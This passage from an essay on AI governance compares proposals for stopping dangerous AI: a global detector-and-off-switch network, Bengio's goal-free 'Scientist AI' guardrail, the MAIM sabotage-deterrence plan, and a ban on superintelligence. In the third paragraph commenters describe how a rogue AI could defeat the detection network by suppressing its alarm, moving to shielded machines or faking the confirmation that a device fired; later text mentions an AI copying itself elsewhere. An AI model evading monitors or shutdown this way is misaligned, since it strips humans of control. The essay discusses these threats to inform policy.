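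Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that the proposal sounded less scary only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused. He also asked about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are.

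This criticism is fair. Spreading the work among many institutions makes it less likely that one of them will seize power, but somebody still has to deal with any country that refuses. Another commenter suspected that the pulse devices would in practice be missiles, which raises the question of whether a network in the United States would fire them at a rogue AI that seemed to be in Russia or China.

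The commenters also disagreed about whether a clever AI system could disable the network. One pointed out that engineers can already build computers that are practically impossible to hack, because they run fixed code, accept very little input from outside and check one another's results. Another replied that a detector of rogue AI couldn't be so simple, because it would have to analyse huge amounts of data from unsafe computers and receive regular updates. The AI system could suppress the alarm while it moved to shielded machines, or fake the signal confirming that a device had fired. The second commenter has the stronger argument, at least about detectors. It may be possible to make the off switch itself very simple and secure, but people would still need a working detector to know when to use it.

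Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has tried to make the defenders' AI safer. In 2023 he proposed a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries, under democratic oversight, to develop defences against rogue AI. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how uncertain the answers were. The system could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent, estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

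If Bengio's plan works, it offers much of what people want from a guardian without building a machine that has goals. But a guardrail restrains only the agents whose owners install it, so it can't do much about a reckless developer elsewhere. People might also turn the adviser back into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out every answer. The plan therefore needs good security and some way to deal with developers who decline to join.

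### Sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a plan for dealing with such developers. They argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it, since losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it could let the rival dominate everyone else. A state that sees a rival trying to build one may therefore sabotage the project, first by secretly interfering with the AI's training and eventually perhaps by bombing the data centre.

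Hendrycks and his co-authors call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" that has helped deter nuclear war. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotaging a data centre is fairly easy. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to say clearly how they would escalate, open their data centres to some inspection and build them far from cities.

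Their proposal weighs against building a guardian AI. Rivals would be unable to tell a state building an unstoppable protector from a state trying to take over the world, so they would have the same reason to attack either one.

Critics, including analysts at the RAND research institute, questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an attack that everybody can see. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, at a research project whose progress it may not be able to see. Suppose there are 40 large AI projects and two are dangerous. If spies detect a dangerous project 80% of the time and wrongly accuse a harmless one 10% of the time, they will on average accuse 1.6 dangerous projects and 3.8 harmless ones. If every accused project were attacked, about seven in ten attacks would hit harmless projects, and the victims might retaliate.

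Inspections would improve those odds and help states act in time, which matters even more. Sabotage can stop a training run, but once the AI has copied itself elsewhere or can defend its own data centre, an attack may come too late. If AI research speeds up suddenly, there could be very little time between clear evidence of danger and loss of control. States would then have to act on weaker evidence, and so would make more mistakes.

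Threats of sabotage don't deter everyone, either. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that terrorists and other rogue actors need different treatment, and want governments to track advanced chips, stop smuggling and prevent the theft of trained models. This is plausible while dangerous AI needs a large data centre, but it would stop working if a small group could build it on ordinary computers.

### Prohibition

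The simplest alternative is for nobody to build the dangerous system. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, whose early signatories included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports doing it.

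Taken literally, those conditions would permanently forbid a superintelligent guardian, because nobody can build an uncontrollable system controllably. The demand for public support also answers the objection about consent. But the ban covers only superintelligence, and a system can be prepotent without being superintelligent. A system that was poor at most things could still overrun the planet by copying itself very quickly. Critch and Krueger's economy of automated companies could escape human control without any of the companies building a superintelligence. A ban meant to ensure human survival would have to cover these cases too, and inspectors would find an economy much harder to assess than a training run.

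A ban can only work by preventing a prepotent system from being built, because it does nothing against one that already exists. It therefore needs inspectors who can find cheats and governments willing to act on what they find. In practice that means something like an existential safety system, backed by the threat of force. Yudkowsky himself reached this position in 2023, when he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and said that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. Such enforcement is at least as forceful as most of what Critch objected to, but governments would carry it out openly under an agreed law, rather than a laboratory acting alone in secret.

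A treaty banning prepotent AI isn't itself prepotent merely because one country, or even ten, can't break it. The treaty would end if every government and citizen agreed to end it, whereas an unstoppable AI guardian would remain even then. This is a reply to anyone who objects that a lasting ban would have to be unstoppable too, since a ban that people could lift would eventually fail.
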